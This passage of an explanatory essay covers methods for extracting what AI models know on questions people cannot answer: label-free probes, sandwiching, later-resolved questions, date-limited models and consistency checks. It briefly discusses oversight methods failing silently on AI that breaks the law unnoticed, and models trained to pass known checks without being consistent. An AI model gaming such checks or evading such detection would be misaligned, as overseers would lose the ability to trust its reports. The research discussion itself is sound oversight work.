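relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

where G stands for the scores on arithmetic, P for the scores on political statements, and μ for the average of each group. Suppose both groups average zero and the arithmetic scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores also have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 50%. If theirs is only 0.25, it rises to 94%. The last term lowers the result for a method that has merely learned to tell arithmetic from politics.

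Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. Their confidence was similar for values and sums. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal statements as correct.

This is a problem for Burns's plan to recognise a model's own conclusions by their confidence on questions where people have no view. A value statement differs somewhat from an unanswered question about a compound's chemistry, but if a method can give confident answers where there is nothing to know, its confidence is weak evidence that the model knows something.

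### Two partial remedies and silent failure

Canavan and colleagues hoped that ensembles would help because truth might be among a model's salient features even when it isn't the most salient one. They also hoped that combining the two approaches would let the easy labels rule out irrelevant features found in the hard set. Both ideas helped in some cases. For example, ensembles of principal components avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity one. No method did reliably well on all three challenges.

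The study didn't test fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training or internal coherence maximization, though it did test bootstrapping, which is related to the last of these and takes less compute. It also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with the search. Its mix of arithmetic and politics is unrealistic, and some methods failed on it just by separating the two subjects. Still, the professor, the political leaning and the rare malicious program all resemble things a developer would meet in practice.

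The failures in these experiments were visible only because somebody had the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failure, in which a label-free method fails in use and nothing in its output shows it. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. No one could collect labelled cases of such behaviour, so the method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. They apply the warning to their own three benchmarks too, because a method could pass them all and still run into some other problem in use.

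Researchers have several ways to get closer to questions nobody can answer. They differ mainly in where the correct answers come from.

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Experts, who stay out until the end | Some people can still do the task |
| Later-resolved questions | Events or research after training ended | Only questions that get settled count |
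| Date-limited models | Discoveries made after the training text stops | Later text leaks in, and the models are weak |
| Consistency checks | None needed | Passing doesn't show that an answer is right |

### Experts who stay out until the end

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, a model is more capable at some task than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. When the participants are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did. Researchers then revise the technique and repeat the exercise, hoping to find one that works the first time, without experts to correct it.

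Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable 52-billion-parameter assistant. One set of questions came from specialist exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question.

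| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together clearly did better than either alone. But the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which of their strategies worked, something they could not do with the compound. Bowman and colleagues say that showing the answers removed one of the main difficulties, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also left out one unusually able participant from each group of five and used existing answer keys in place of experts.

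The participants' overconfidence is more worrying than their accuracy. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum of 99% confidence, the answer was right 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

Carro and colleagues' debate experiment with misinformed people has a similar structure, since the researchers knew which statements were true. Such tests can show whether an overseer copes with a real capability gap, but not what happens when the AI surpasses the experts too, because then nobody can do the final check.

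### Answers that arrive later

A developer can avoid relying on experts by recording a method's answers to open questions and checking them once the real answers are known. If an answer didn't exist when training ended, the model can't have memorized it and no overseer can have supplied it. The neuroscience experiment described earlier, where models picked out real findings more often than experts did, came close to this test.

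*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had AI systems propose research questions in astronomy as if they were working at a series of past dates, then judged the questions by whether later papers answered them. Later papers answered 14.7% of one system's questions from before June 2024, when its underlying model's training data ended, and 16.0% of those from after it. The rate should have dropped after that date if the system had succeeded by remembering those papers.

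That is decent evidence against memorization, but the questions were broad. Later papers touched on at least 92% of them at every date but resolved few. A system can do well on this kind of test by choosing subjects that researchers are bound to keep studying.

Comparing models by their forecasting scores can also mislead. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) points out that a stronger model may score worse than a weaker one just because its training data ended earlier. And people could already settle questions that resolve within a year or two, unlike questions about liver damage over ten years.

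### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can avoid the wait by using date-limited models, which they train only on text from before some date and then ask about later discoveries. This would be close to ideal for Burns's problem. In 1930, for instance, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, though much of the evidence was already in print. A label-free method applied to a model trained on text up to 1930 could find either what geologists thought or what the evidence implied, and we now know which was right.

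The first difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured its surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, using

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But the model also contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such information can enter the training data through a wrongly dated document or a modern editor's footnote.

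Luo, Shinnick and colleagues went further to prevent this in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They filtered out library stamps and web addresses, built the model's vocabulary from the old text alone, and trained it to follow instructions using only answers made of words from pre-1913 sources plus a short list of function words. They then compared several models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose for the historical models after their cutoffs, while it stayed fairly flat for a modern model.

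Even this pattern can mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, found that surprise also rose for a model whose training data included the later test text. Changes in the writing can apparently raise surprise without any cutoff, so researchers need control models.

The other difficulty is that these models aren't very capable. The 1913 model got 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions right, while a smaller modern model got 77.4%. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of such projects, reports that a model trained on text from before 1900 mostly failed to arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity, even when its developer described the key experiments to it. The model did once suggest that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon.

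Testing a method for extracting hidden knowledge requires a model that has some. If the method found only the opinions of 1913 in a 1913 model, researchers couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the model contained nothing better. Larger models may fix this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion words and word-pieces of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

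### Checking answers against one another

Consistency checks are the only one of these tests that a developer can run on the unanswered questions themselves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy some relation P, then the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … must satisfy a relation Q. For example, a model's probability that the new compound damages someone's liver within ten years must not be lower than its probability that this happens within five years. If it is lower, we know that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, even if we don't know which.

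One test of this method used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far better than any human player. In positions with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of the position, so even a beginner can tell that something is wrong if Leela evaluates the two boards very differently. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of such equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 cases. Some rotations and reflections changed a player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69%.

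Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made it play better but reduced these errors only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A deliberate search for errors found up to nine times more than random sampling did. Random checks may therefore make a capable system look safer than it is.

OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, broke the rules more often in its forecasts. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but they missed by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Its violations of Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, exceeded the same threshold in 58.8% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues told it to consider both a question and its opposite before answering, the 10.9% fell to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to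 pass the checks people have thought of may not make it consistent in general.

A model could pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would give opposite outcomes probabilities that sum to 100%, give paraphrases the same probability, and satisfy Bayes' rule. In the author-gender test by Wen and colleagues, the human labels were also perfectly consistent, but only 60% accurate.

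*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that consistency correlated strongly with accuracy across a range of forecasters, on questions that had since been settled. Extending this result to questions nobody can settle relies on the third premise.

### Which evidence to train on and which to hold back

Developers who have both labels and consistency checks can train on one and keep the other for validation. Christiano raised this choice in a reply to Burns and wasn't sure which option was better. He had already warned that a method that needs labels to perform well has probably overfitted to them.

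Ten labelled questions are much stronger evidence for a feature if a search picks it before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose a search turns up 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the truth, and a developer keeps whichever best fits the labels. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten by luck, so about one of the 1,000 will probably do so. If a label-free search instead settles on a single feature first, that feature has only about a 0.1% chance of matching all ten by luck.

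Fresh labels would expose a feature that matched by luck, but not one that tracks human opinion, as ARC's vault example showed. So if CCS alone gets 55% and adding labels raises it to 95%, picking out the feature depends mostly on the labels, and they can do that only where people know the answers. The improvement may also come from labels specifying the task rather than from overfitting, as Christiano noted about the labelled probes in the 2022 results.

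Burns thought that if a probe trained on labels also turned out to be consistent in ways people can check, this would provide little further information. That seems right, but finding an inconsistency would be informative, because a probe that contradicts itself about new compounds is faulty on exactly the questions where labels are missing.

The stress tests don't settle which way to train the probe. The probe trained on easy labels was best at spotting malicious commands after unbalanced training, but it followed political leaning like most of the others. A developer could train one probe each way and compare their answers on the unknown questions. If the two disagree about whether a compound is safe, the developer knows that at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may be predicting what a toxicologist would say rather than whether the compound is safe.
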